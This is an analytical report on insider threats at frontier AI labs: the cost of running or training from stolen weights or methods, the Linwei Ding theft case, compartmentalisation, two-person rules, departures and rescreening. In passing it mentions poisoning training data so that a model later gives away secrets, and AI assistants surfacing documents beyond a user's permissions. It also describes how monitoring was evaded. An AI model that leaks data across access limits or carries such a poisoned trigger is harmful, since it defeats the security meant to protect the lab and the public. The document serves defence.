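A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The weights of the largest models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes, but a thief could rent them. Renting eight chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $580 a day, if eight are enough.

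Bank statements can't show that a salaried engineer lacks $580. Checking for cloud accounts doesn't help either, because anyone can open one in a few minutes and an employer can't see an account in a spouse's name. Assessors should therefore assume that anyone who can copy the weights could also run them.

Money still limits how much a thief could do with the model. One copy could answer questions about weapons or look for flaws in one company's software. Running thousands of copies at once would take far more hardware and be harder to hide. But for the 25 custodians in the invented lab, a finding that they lack the means adds very little protection.

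### Training from a stolen method

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. No employee could spend that much, but someone who stole a finished method wouldn't need to, because a lab's spending also covers serving customers and running experiments to find out which methods work. The thief could go straight to the final training run.

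A model's final training run can cost far less than the lab spends overall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The servers did other work too, so the gap overstates what a thief would save. Still, an assessor who compares a person's resources with a lab's whole budget will clear too many people.

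Data may be harder to obtain than the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the recent gain in efficiency probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, someone who knows a model's design but not how the lab prepares its data lacks much of what they need to reproduce it. Someone with access to the finished model could partly make up for this through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the reduction in compute may not carry over to frontier systems.

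Company registrations are among the most useful evidence because they are often public and a lab can search them without relying on the employee's honesty, provided it looks in the right country and language. Financial disclosures and lists of outside posts depend on what the person chooses to report. A contract to rent thousands of chips for several months would be strong evidence, but the cloud provider holds it and generally has no reason to tell the employer.

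All these records are better at showing that someone has the means than that they don't. But for a run that costs $100 million, an assessor can reasonably start by presuming that a salaried engineer can't pay for it, then look for exceptions, such as a family fortune, a seat on a start-up's board or a group of colleagues planning to leave together.

### Passing material to a sponsor

If an employee has a sponsor, their own finances matter only if they make an offer more tempting. A well-known researcher may be able to find a sponsor by sending one message to a recruiter.

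Contact with recruiters is weak evidence, because a large share of a lab's staff probably hear from one every few months. An accepted job offer or a title at another company is much stronger evidence, particularly if the person has hidden it.

A sponsor may not need any files either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how algorithmic insights get out, mainly by asking experts. Ten people attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten more took part remotely. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five levels of attacker, and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find gaps. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases.

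They arrived at 44 attack vectors, or distinct techniques for obtaining an insight. Of these, 38 came from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones were:

- drawing information out of people in apparently innocent conversation;
- obtaining it from former employees;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hiding recording devices inside it;
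- poisoning training data so that a model later gives away secrets.

An insight can leak when someone says it aloud or displays it on a screen. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Workshop participants thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. By contrast, a copy of the weights has to pass through a network or leave on a drive, which gives the lab a chance to notice it.

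Knowing what failed is valuable too. A researcher who mentions over dinner that three promising approaches didn't work has saved a rival the effort of trying them, and may not think of this as a leak.

The 44 vectors reflect expert opinion about what is possible, not a count of actual thefts. The listed participants include three experts in attacks through human sources but only one in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging how a spy would get a researcher to talk than how much a rival could build from what the researcher said.

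Leaks also make it hard to establish that someone lacks the rest of the knowledge needed to build a system. An engineer who works only on data cleaning may learn about the training schedule at lunch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest code from projects the user isn't allowed to open. Compartmentalisation can reduce such leaks, but an assessor who relies only on permission records will underestimate what people know.

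### How long a finding lasts

A finding that someone can't afford to train a model goes out of date as training gets cheaper. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, matching the result of a $100 million run costs about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this rate, but it comes from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023.

Epoch AI's newer best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. An assessor can use such a rate to estimate how long a finding will hold:

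t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

Here t is the number of years until the person can afford the run, C is its cost today, B is the amount they could raise and r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. The table assumes a $100 million run, a person who could raise $5 million and a constant price per unit of compute.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until $5 million is enough |
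|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twofold | $50 million | $25 million | 4.3 years |
| Threefold | $33 million | $11 million | 2.7 years |
| Tenfold | $10 million | $1 million | 1.3 years |
| Fiftyfold | $2 million | $40,000 | 9 months |

A finding that would stay valid for nearly three years at the old rate stays valid for about 16 months at the newer one. If the lab reviewed people's means every five years, it would rely on outdated findings at every rate in the table.

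None of these rates is well established. Researchers don't know how much compute many models used, and few tests of ability stay useful for long, because models soon reach the top scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives individual estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and calls its own method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a range of twofold to sixfold from a 2024 study.

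At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached an existing level of ability with less compute than any model before them. Someone with a stolen method would be trying to catch up, so this is arguably the right thing to measure, even if the estimate is too high. A lab would be safer using tenfold than threefold, since a figure that is too high would only lead to an extra review.

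One person's costs may fall more slowly than these averages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the measured gains depend on scale. A small project would therefore benefit less. In one of the paper's comparisons, as described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The averages also apply only to people who keep learning about new methods. Someone who takes a method in 2026 and then relies on it alone will pay roughly as much for compute in 2028.

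The person would also end up with an outdated model. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a start-up that matched today's best model in two years would be well behind its competitors. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not better models exist.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of using a model to reach a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but less than fivefold a year two years later.

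The 13-fold figure is more useful for judging how long a theft would give someone an advantage than for estimating costs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that continues, a person without the means to steal or train a model with today's abilities may only have to wait. An assessor shouldn't put the 13-fold figure into the formula for training costs. It doesn't give the cost of running stolen weights either, because prices can fall when a newer, more efficient model matches an older one's score, while the stolen model stays the same.

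### Linwei Ding and his backers

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, was looking for a job in China well before he uploaded any of the company's files. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he began messaging a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, about a year after joining Google. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success.

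In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing data-security start-up called Rongshu. That month he also began uploading material from Google's internal network to a personal account. He had been copying text and screenshots into a notes program on his work laptop, and he now turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, in which prosecutors identified 105 alleged trade secrets. A Google investigator testified that copying the material this way removed the authors' names and folder details that the company's monitoring software checked for.

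Yuan offered Ding a job as chief technology officer in June 2022, at about $14,000 a month. When Yuan later asked about one of Google's internal libraries, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that his knowledge would not be once he left Google. He was wrong if that knowledge included trade secrets, but his answer shows why checking for stolen files isn't enough.

The two men planned to buy many Nvidia chips and tried to raise between $5 million and $8 million. They met three prominent investment firms in April 2023, but none invested. One wanted a fuller explanation of how the technology would work. Ding then left Rongshu and applied to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that normally invested $300,000 for a 7 per cent stake. Prosecutors said he invented a reference from a Google vice-president and set up an email account in the man's name.

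In October 2023 Ding registered Zhisuan and hired two full-time employees and a part-time one. The next month he told the head of MiraclePlus that a state-owned company in Shanghai would invest 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and supply compute if MiraclePlus took part. His backers' means therefore mattered far more than his own, and he was using his work at Google to attract them. An assessor can't treat access and means as independent, because access to valuable material can itself attract investors.

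How much Ding received is unclear. The Wire China reports that he signed an investment agreement with MiraclePlus on 20 November. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the US State Department, whose sanctions also cover MiraclePlus and three affiliates, says the firm provided seed capital. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested. The reported agreement and the denial could both be true if MiraclePlus signed but never paid.

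Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Ding was in China, and an intern was swiping his badge in California to make it look as if he was at the office. An investigator asked Ding on a video call whether he had another job. He said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

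By the time of that call, MiraclePlus had published a profile of Ding that described his start-up and his work at Google. A search for his name in Chinese might have found the profile, or the company registered two months earlier. Instead, Google learned of his presentation to investors from an outside tip in late December. It suspended his access within an hour and referred the case to the FBI on 5 January. Agents searched his home the next day, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

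The jury took less than three hours to convict him. Besides the prison sentence of just under a year, the judge ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, Mint reports. The Justice Department is appealing the judge's August decision to dismiss the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press.

Ding might have failed even if nobody had caught him. A defence witness thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. His lack of means probably limited the damage, at least for the 19 months between his first uploads and his exposure. It also forced him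 to advertise, which is how Google found out about the theft.

### Founders, the wealthy and shareholders

The main objection to requiring that people lack the means to build or run a system is that it would bar the people who run AI labs. A founder knows the methods, knows rich people and can hire engineers. Many senior researchers could raise money within weeks of resigning. A lab that applied the rule strictly would have to exclude its most knowledgeable people and give their work to colleagues unknown to investors.

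The rule also fits badly with financial screening. Heavy debt already counts against a candidate under the SEAD-4 guidelines. If wealth counts against them too, the screening would favour people who have enough money to refuse a bribe but not enough to rent a data centre.

These are good reasons not to use the test as a bar to employment. Wealth doesn't show whether someone would steal, and an assessor should record it separately from any doubts about character. But the lab relies more on the loyalty of wealthy people, which is another reason for founders to give up the ability to copy the weights.

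Large grants of shares raise the same problem for ordinary staff. Suppose an engineer owns $20 million of shares in the lab. The engineer can't pay for a $100 million training run today, but could pay to match its result in about 18 months if costs fall threefold a year, or in about eight months if they fall tenfold. Five engineers with the same holdings could pool their money and pay for the run today.

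An engineer's shares in a lab probably encourage loyalty until they are sold. Employees often can't sell shares in a private company freely, and a theft that damaged the lab would make the shares worth less. After selling, the engineer can spend the money on chips and no longer has that incentive to protect the lab's value. A lab should therefore check how much money people can spend, and check again after any large sale of shares. Paying staff in cash instead of shares would only give them spendable money sooner.

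Private wealth might matter most because it lets a thief avoid investors. Ding spent months pitching for $5 million to $8 million, and his public presentation exposed him. An engineer who already had that much money could have set up the same company without telling anyone outside it.

A lab would learn more about whether employees could build or run a system by asking about stakes in other AI companies, large purchases of computing power and plans to start a business than by asking for their net worth. Very few engineers have a reason to reserve a thousand chips, whereas a net worth of a few million dollars is common among them. Asking every employee for their net worth would also be intrusive and would mostly identify people who joined the lab early.

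## Keeping insiders from gathering the means, during and after employment

A project can limit how much of the system any one employee can put together, even though it can't control how much money employees have or whom they know. It can split the research so that few people know the whole method, and require two people for any operation on the weights. These limits weaken when someone resigns, because a new employer or an investor can supply the compute, money and colleagues that the person lacked.

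### Dividing the work into compartments

Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person sees only what they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the main principle for protecting algorithmic insights, since a lab can't confine insights to a few guarded servers as it can weights. A thief who breaks into one compartment gets only the information in it, and fewer employees know enough to reproduce the whole system.

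They illustrate the idea with an invented company whose training team has a recipe that needs far less compute than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, on the data team, has to find out how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. The company's insight security level determines how she gets the answer.

| Level | How the company separates information | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
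|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Secure logins and encryption, but no compartments | She opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe. |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary. |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement, which software enforces | A member of the training team writes a summary without the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. |
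| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; software that tracks copies | Two authorised people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked. |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings and networks; nobody works in two of the top compartments at once | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrative office takes her request, and a summary arrives on removable media under the control of two people. |

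ISL2 costs little, but it depends on managers' judgement, and a disloyal employee with a plausible reason can still request material. The records at ISL3 seem the most valuable addition for catching insiders. Someone who requests material from one team after another creates a pattern that software can flag, even if each request looks reasonable.

The burden on research rises steeply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company operates, and to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions apply to everyday conversations and documents. If each of the 500 people at SenL-3 in the invented lab needs one answer a week from another compartment, and colleagues spend two and a half hours preparing and checking each answer, this would take 1,250 hours a week, or the work of about 31 full-time staff.

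The lost hours may matter less than the ideas staff never have, which no company can measure. A summary answers Dr Chen's question, but if she had read the recipe itself, she might have spotted an error in it or thought of a better one.

In return, the lab makes the complete method harder for a sponsor to obtain. If the method is spread across four compartments, the sponsor needs four insiders instead of one. If each recruitment attempt has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the operation, the sponsor has a 70 per cent chance of recruiting one person unnoticed but only a 24 per cent chance of recruiting all four.

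That calculation assumes that the sponsor needs every part. A rival with good training methods might want only the lab's data preparation, and one insider could provide that. Some people, such as the research leaders who decide what goes into the next model, also have to see across compartments. If ten people oversee all four compartments, the sponsor need only approach those ten. A lab should therefore keep this group small and vet its members more thoroughly than their computer permissions alone would suggest.

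### Access to code at OpenAI

NDTV reports, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that anyone who could access the company's code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The sources said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. Software companies often do this so that an engineer can update a shared piece of code for every project at once. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some would-be thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The sources also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

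OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, or critical details of its models such as the weights. The company and one of the five people also said OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts could be true, since the shared code may reveal a lot about many projects while the most valuable material is stored elsewhere. An assessor would need to know how much of the training recipe a patient reader could piece together from the shared code to judge the danger, and neither account is enough to determine this.

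Broad internal access also makes outside attacks more damaging. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

An internal AI assistant can also undo compartments by finding documents an employee would not have known to look for. According to a court filing described by NDTV, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder, used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had also tried to hire him for an AI start-up there. Mint reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character"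 and said prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recording, not with stealing secrets or acting for a foreign state. Whatever the court decides, a lab should give such a tool no more access than the person using it has.

Security takes engineers away from other work. One person told reporters that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Employees had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, so the company probably put speed first for some years, though OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

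### The two-person rule

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to one person, even if the lab has divided its information carefully. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must approve or carry out a critical action together. Software can enforce this by splitting an encryption key between two custodians, so that neither can unlock the weights alone.

Suppose each of two custodians has a 0.05 per cent chance of being disloyal. If the two are independent, meaning that one person's disloyalty does not change the probability of the other's, the chance that both are disloyal is 0.0005 × 0.0005, or 0.000025 per cent (one in four million). But if a disloyal custodian has a 10 per cent chance of having a disloyal partner, the chance is 0.0005 × 0.10, or 0.005 per cent. This is 200 times higher, though still a tenth of the risk from a single custodian.

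If one custodian is disloyal, the other is probably more likely to be disloyal too. A sponsor who knows about the rule will try to recruit two people. The custodians may have got their jobs through the same friend, or share a belief that everyone should have the weights. The same screening process cleared them both, so a weakness in it may have let both through. The lab can reduce this connection by pairing people who have different managers and did not recommend each other for the job.

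Letting custodians choose their partners would be a mistake, because a disloyal custodian could choose a disloyal colleague. In a group of 25, there is about a 1.2 per cent chance that at least one of a disloyal custodian's 24 colleagues is also disloyal, even if everyone's loyalty is independent. If the lab picks the partner at random, the chance that the partner is disloyal on any one shift is 0.05 per cent.

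The NIST guidance in the SL5 Standard suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. Rotation gives a disloyal custodian less time to befriend and recruit a particular partner, but over a year it will also bring together any two custodians who are already disloyal. If the lab announces each pairing only at the start of the shift, two such people would at least have trouble planning for their shift together.

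A loyal partner who doesn't pay attention may be a bigger problem than a disloyal one. If the second custodian approves one bad request in five without reading it, the chance that the first custodian is disloyal and gets a request through is 0.0005 × 0.20, or 0.01 per cent, which is twice the figure for collusion. A lab can measure inattention by occasionally submitting fake requests that a careful reviewer should refuse.

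Custodians of other valuable secrets share this worry. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy v3.7* covers the people who look after the master key for the system that verifies internet domain names. It warns that neglecting personnel security will jeopardise multi-person control. The two-person rule therefore makes vetting more effective but doesn't replace it.

Thiergart and colleagues add a physical safeguard in case both people fail. Their standard limits how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights, so that a thief couldn't send a large file over the network in a reasonable time. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than three years. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media, and a lab should watch those most closely.

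### What staff sign

The two-person rule can't cover what people remember or what they do outside the lab, so a project has to rely largely on contracts for those. Before receiving access, a person signs an access agreement, accepting certain duties in return. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, makes these duties heavier with each Sensitivity Level.

| Grade | Duties added | People in the invented lab |
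|---|---|---:|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement that the lab monitors its systems | 1,400 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on outside employment | 500 |
| SenL-4 | Acknowledgement of the two-person rule; notice of travel | 75 |
| SenL-5 | Special procedures for custodians; restrictions after employment | 25 |

Staff sign the agreement again every year, and also when their grade changes, when the lab rescreens them, or when the agreement itself changes. The yearly signing reminds people of duties they have forgotten and gives them a regular occasion to mention a new advisory post.

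The agreement's limits on outside employment deal most directly with the means to build a system. A second job can give someone compute, investors and colleagues while they still have access to the lab's material. Requiring approval for paid or unpaid roles in AI, company directorships and shares in private AI companies makes more sense than a total ban, which would also stop people from teaching an evening class. An employee can lie, as Linwei Ding did when Google asked whether he had another job, but a false signed statement gives the employer clear grounds to withdraw access.

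Employees can report foreign contacts only if they notice them. Mint describes a training scenario at OpenAI in which a spy with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, acting friendly and asking an employee about work. Few people would think to report a conversation with another parent, so a lab that wants useful reports has to explain what recruitment looks like and avoid punishing people who report something harmless.

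Restrictions after employment begin only at SenL-5, which seems the wrong place. A custodian who leaves loses access to the weights the same day and, unless they have already made a copy, has little to take to a new employer. But the 40 or so researchers in the invented lab who know most of the training recipe will still know it after they leave, and even at SenL-4 the standard's tiers would put no special restriction on what they did then.

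### When someone leaves

An assessor may correctly find that a researcher lacks the means to build a system, but that finding can be out of date as soon as the researcher joins a company with a data centre. If 15 per cent of the 40 people who know the recipe leave each year and the lab replaces them, after three years there will be 18 former employees who know some version of it and whom the lab no longer monitors or rescreens.

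The lab has most influence over people before it gives them access, because someone about to start a well-paid job will usually sign a document that they would have no reason to sign on their last day. A NIST control reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit, has employers explain any binding duties that continue after employment and get a signed acknowledgement before giving people access.

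When someone leaves, Alabama OIT has employers hold an exit interview about confidentiality and possible limits on future jobs, and collect badges, laptops and the devices used for logging in. It notes that some people won't be available for an interview. An AI lab should also review the person's downloads and searches from the previous few months, because someone who plans to take files will probably do so before resigning.

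A lab also needs to check that the person's access has ended. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI, found a fault in Apple's login system and used it to read confidential files for several weeks while in his new job. According to Anadolu's *Could Apple’s lawsuit become OpenAI’s biggest legal threat?*, Apple also alleges that OpenAI circulated an internal Apple document on exit checks and advised recruits on how to avoid extra scrutiny. OpenAI and Liu deny wrongdoing. If leavers can learn the procedure in advance, a lab shouldn't rely on a fixed set of checks in the final week.

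### Non-competes, paid notice and trade secrets

California employers generally can't forbid a departing researcher from joining a rival, even for a year. A state law dating from 1872 voids such non-compete agreements, with narrow exceptions such as for someone who sells a business. Since 2024, California has also forbidden employers to try to enforce them, even if the employee signed the agreement in another state. Most frontier labs therefore can't use the simplest way to keep a departing employee from acquiring the means to build a system.

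A paid notice period, often called garden leave, can achieve part of the same aim. The person resigns but stays on the payroll for some months with no work or access, and still owes the company loyalty as an employee. This is hard to impose in California, because most employees there can resign at once and a court might treat a long compulsory notice period as a disguised non-compete. A voluntary period would be safer, with the person free to stay on full pay for up to six months or leave sooner.

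The invented lab could afford six months' paid leave for the people who matter most. If six of the 40 leave the lab each year and earn $1 million each, their paid leave costs $3 million a year, slightly more than the lab's whole vetting bill. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, a six-month-old recipe needs about three times as much compute as the newest one. The leave is therefore a significant handicap for someone joining a commercial race, but it does little to stop a person who wants to build a model with today's dangerous abilities, or who talks to the new employer during the leave.

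Trade-secret law allows people to change jobs but forbids them to take protected information with them. Under the federal statute, as Anadolu explains, a company must identify the information, show that it took reasonable steps to protect it and prove that it had economic value because the public didn't know it. The need to show reasonable steps gives labs a commercial reason to compartmentalise. A company that let every engineer read its training recipe would find it harder to persuade a court that it had treated the recipe as a secret.

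Trade secret law doesn't let a company claim an employee's general skill and experience, even if the employee gained them at the company's expense. Knowing how to rescue an unstable training run is probably skill. The exact mix of data for an unreleased model is probably a secret, whether the person carries it on a drive or in their head. The knowledge that three promising approaches failed is harder to classify, since a good researcher can't forget it and will avoid repeating the work.

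Courts usually won't intervene without evidence of wrongdoing or a real threat of it. Federal law doesn't let a judge restrict someone's new job merely because of what that person knows, and California courts reject the argument that a departing employee will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. A lab that suspects a former researcher of using its recipe inside a rival's closed systems may never get such evidence.

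### Lawsuits over departing staff

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to hold a rival responsible for what departing employees took. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, claiming that eight of its former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised complaint. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her finding that allegations about OpenAI's own conduct were "notably absent".

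The revised complaint also failed. It relied on Xuechen Li, an engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that on 15 June Judge Lin found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't refile it. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

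Apple has had more success so far. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, Liu and Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president who now runs OpenAI's hardware work. The dispute is about consumer devices, not AI models, but it covers most of the ways a new employer might benefit from a former employee's knowledge. Apple alleges that OpenAI asked job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews. In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

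At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* calls the promise voluntary, but the judge can enforce it. He was reluctant to grant Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that might hold its secrets.

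OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November, alleging that an employee who came from Apple and returned there after six months had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence for this. No court has decided whether either company stole anything. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* gives 19 July 2027 as the trial date for Apple's claims.

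The two cases probably went differently because Apple made detailed allegations about OpenAI's own conduct, which xAI could not. Neither suit could have removed the knowledge people had already gained. A lab that hires from competitors can protect itself by telling recruits in writing to bring nothing with them, and by keeping interviewers from asking about a candidate's current projects.

### The case for letting people move

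OpenAI's countersuit also argues for employees' freedom to change jobs. Apple's contracts forbid former employees to recruit Apple staff for a year, and OpenAI says the contracts treat nearly all non-public information as confidential, even if it isn't a trade secret. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that, according to OpenAI, these terms unfairly limit people's use of their professional skills and expose them to lawsuits. According to Inquisitr, OpenAI calls the arrangement a "trap" that Apple can spring on any departing employee.

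OpenAI has hired about 400 people from Apple, so it has an interest in winning this argument, but the argument is still a good one when applied to AI researchers. Almost everything they learn at a frontier lab is non-public. A contract that covered all of it would in effect be a non-compete, because they couldn't work anywhere else without fear of a lawsuit.

The arguments for and against the ban on recruiting former colleagues are more evenly balanced. The ban makes it harder for a departing employee to take much of a team with them, and skilled colleagues are among the hardest means of building a system to replace. But it also affects those colleagues, who hear about fewer jobs because of a restriction they never agreed to, and a California appeal court struck down a similar clause in 2018.

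Mobility has some security benefits too. An employee who wants to leave but can't afford to will keep full access while growing more resentful. Labs also promise recruits a fairly open research culture, and NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep one because it attracts staff and helps produce breakthroughs. People who think their employer is reckless can leave and do the work differently, as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021 did. A rule barring anyone who knows the methods from ever acquiring the means to build a system would have prevented that.

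Whenever a researcher changes jobs, a lab's methods can spread to another company, and Mint lists frequent job changes among the ways information leaks. Trade-secret law is a poor tool for limiting the danger to the public, because it protects the owner's commercial interest. A researcher who takes only general skill to a start-up with no security breaks no law, yet that could easily be more dangerous than taking a few minor files to a well-guarded competitor, which may lead to a lawsuit.

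A lab can accept most of that downside. It should offer paid notice to the few dozen people who know the full method for building the system, give them a specific written list of what it considers secret, and let everyone else leave on ordinary confidentiality terms.

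## Keeping a judgement about a person up to date

People also change while they stay in the same job. A researcher whom a lab screened carefully in 2023 may since have divorced, lost money, fallen out with a manager or befriended someone who works for a foreign government, while the file in the security office still describes a trustworthy person. Most known insiders turned after they joined, so a lab that relies on its judgement of someone has to keep checking that judgement.

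### How a judgement goes out of date

The changes that matter differ mainly in who can see them.

| What changes | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|
| Debt | Lenders and credit agencies, often within a month or two |
| A grievance | Colleagues and managers |
| A new partner or business contact | The employee, and sometimes anyone who searches public records |
| Threats to relatives abroad | The employee |
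| An approach by a recruiter | The employee, if they recognise it |

A computer can find a debt or an arrest, but it is unlikely to find out that a policeman threatened an employee's brother in another country. The employee may be too frightened to mention it. A lab therefore tends to learn about the most dangerous changes only if its staff choose to talk.

Recruiters can also create the weakness they need. Mint describes a story that OpenAI tells its staff about a US diplomat in Russia. A foreign espionage operation sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a redhead when he turned her down, and then a young man. A recruiter who fails once can try something else, so an employee who refuses an approach and reports it warns the lab about the next attempt, possibly on a colleague.

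The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* announced charges against Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, who allegedly gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. Prosecutors said Abouammo received hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Alzabarah left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

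Ordinary business travel can also be a warning sign. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Linwei Ding went to China for business meetings in October 2022 and November 2023. The first trip came five months after he began uploading Google's files. A rule requiring staff to give notice of travel would at least have given someone a reason to ask whom he was meeting.

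### The gap between checks

Suppose 200 people have passed a lab's screening, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of turning, which here means deciding to misuse their access. If they turn independently of each other, the chance that at least one does so within t years is:

P = 1 − 0.999^(200t)

Under the SL5 Standard, labs rescreen people at the lowest Sensitivity Level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13 months. The chance that at least one of the 200 people becomes disloyal between checks is about 26 per cent at 18 months and 19 per cent at 13 months. The shorter interval requires 38 per cent more checks.

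Checking more often reduces the time a person has between becoming disloyal and the lab finding out, but it doesn't stop anyone from becoming disloyal. The last two columns of the table assume that every check is perfect and that the lab removes the person at once.

| Interval | Chance that someone turns between checks | Average wait until the next check | Chance that someone who has turned is at work on a given day |
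|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 years | 63% | 30 months | 39% |
| 18 months | 26% | 9 months | 14% |
| 13 months | 19% | 6.5 months | 10% |
| 1 month | 2% | 2 weeks | 1% |

Checks miss some people. If each check catches 80 per cent of those who have turned, and being missed once doesn't make someone more likely to be missed again, the average time before they are caught, with checks every 13 months, rises from 6.5 months to nearly ten. Someone who knows the schedule can also act just after a check and have the full 13 months before the next one. A lab can make this harder by varying the date.

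Nobody can interview 200 people and their referees every month, so a monthly check has to be an automated search of records, which will miss anyone whose change of heart left no record. Suppose it finds 30 per cent of the people who turn, and the other 70 per cent are not found until the 13-month review. The average delay is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 6.5, or 4.7 months. That is a useful improvement on the 6.5 months with the review alone, but still much longer than the two weeks the table gives for monthly checks.

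All these delays are much longer than it takes to copy a file. Rescreening can lead to earlier detection of someone who leaks a little every month, as many spies have done. It does almost nothing to stop a custodian who decides on Monday to take the weights on Tuesday, so the lab has to depend on its two-person rule to prevent that.

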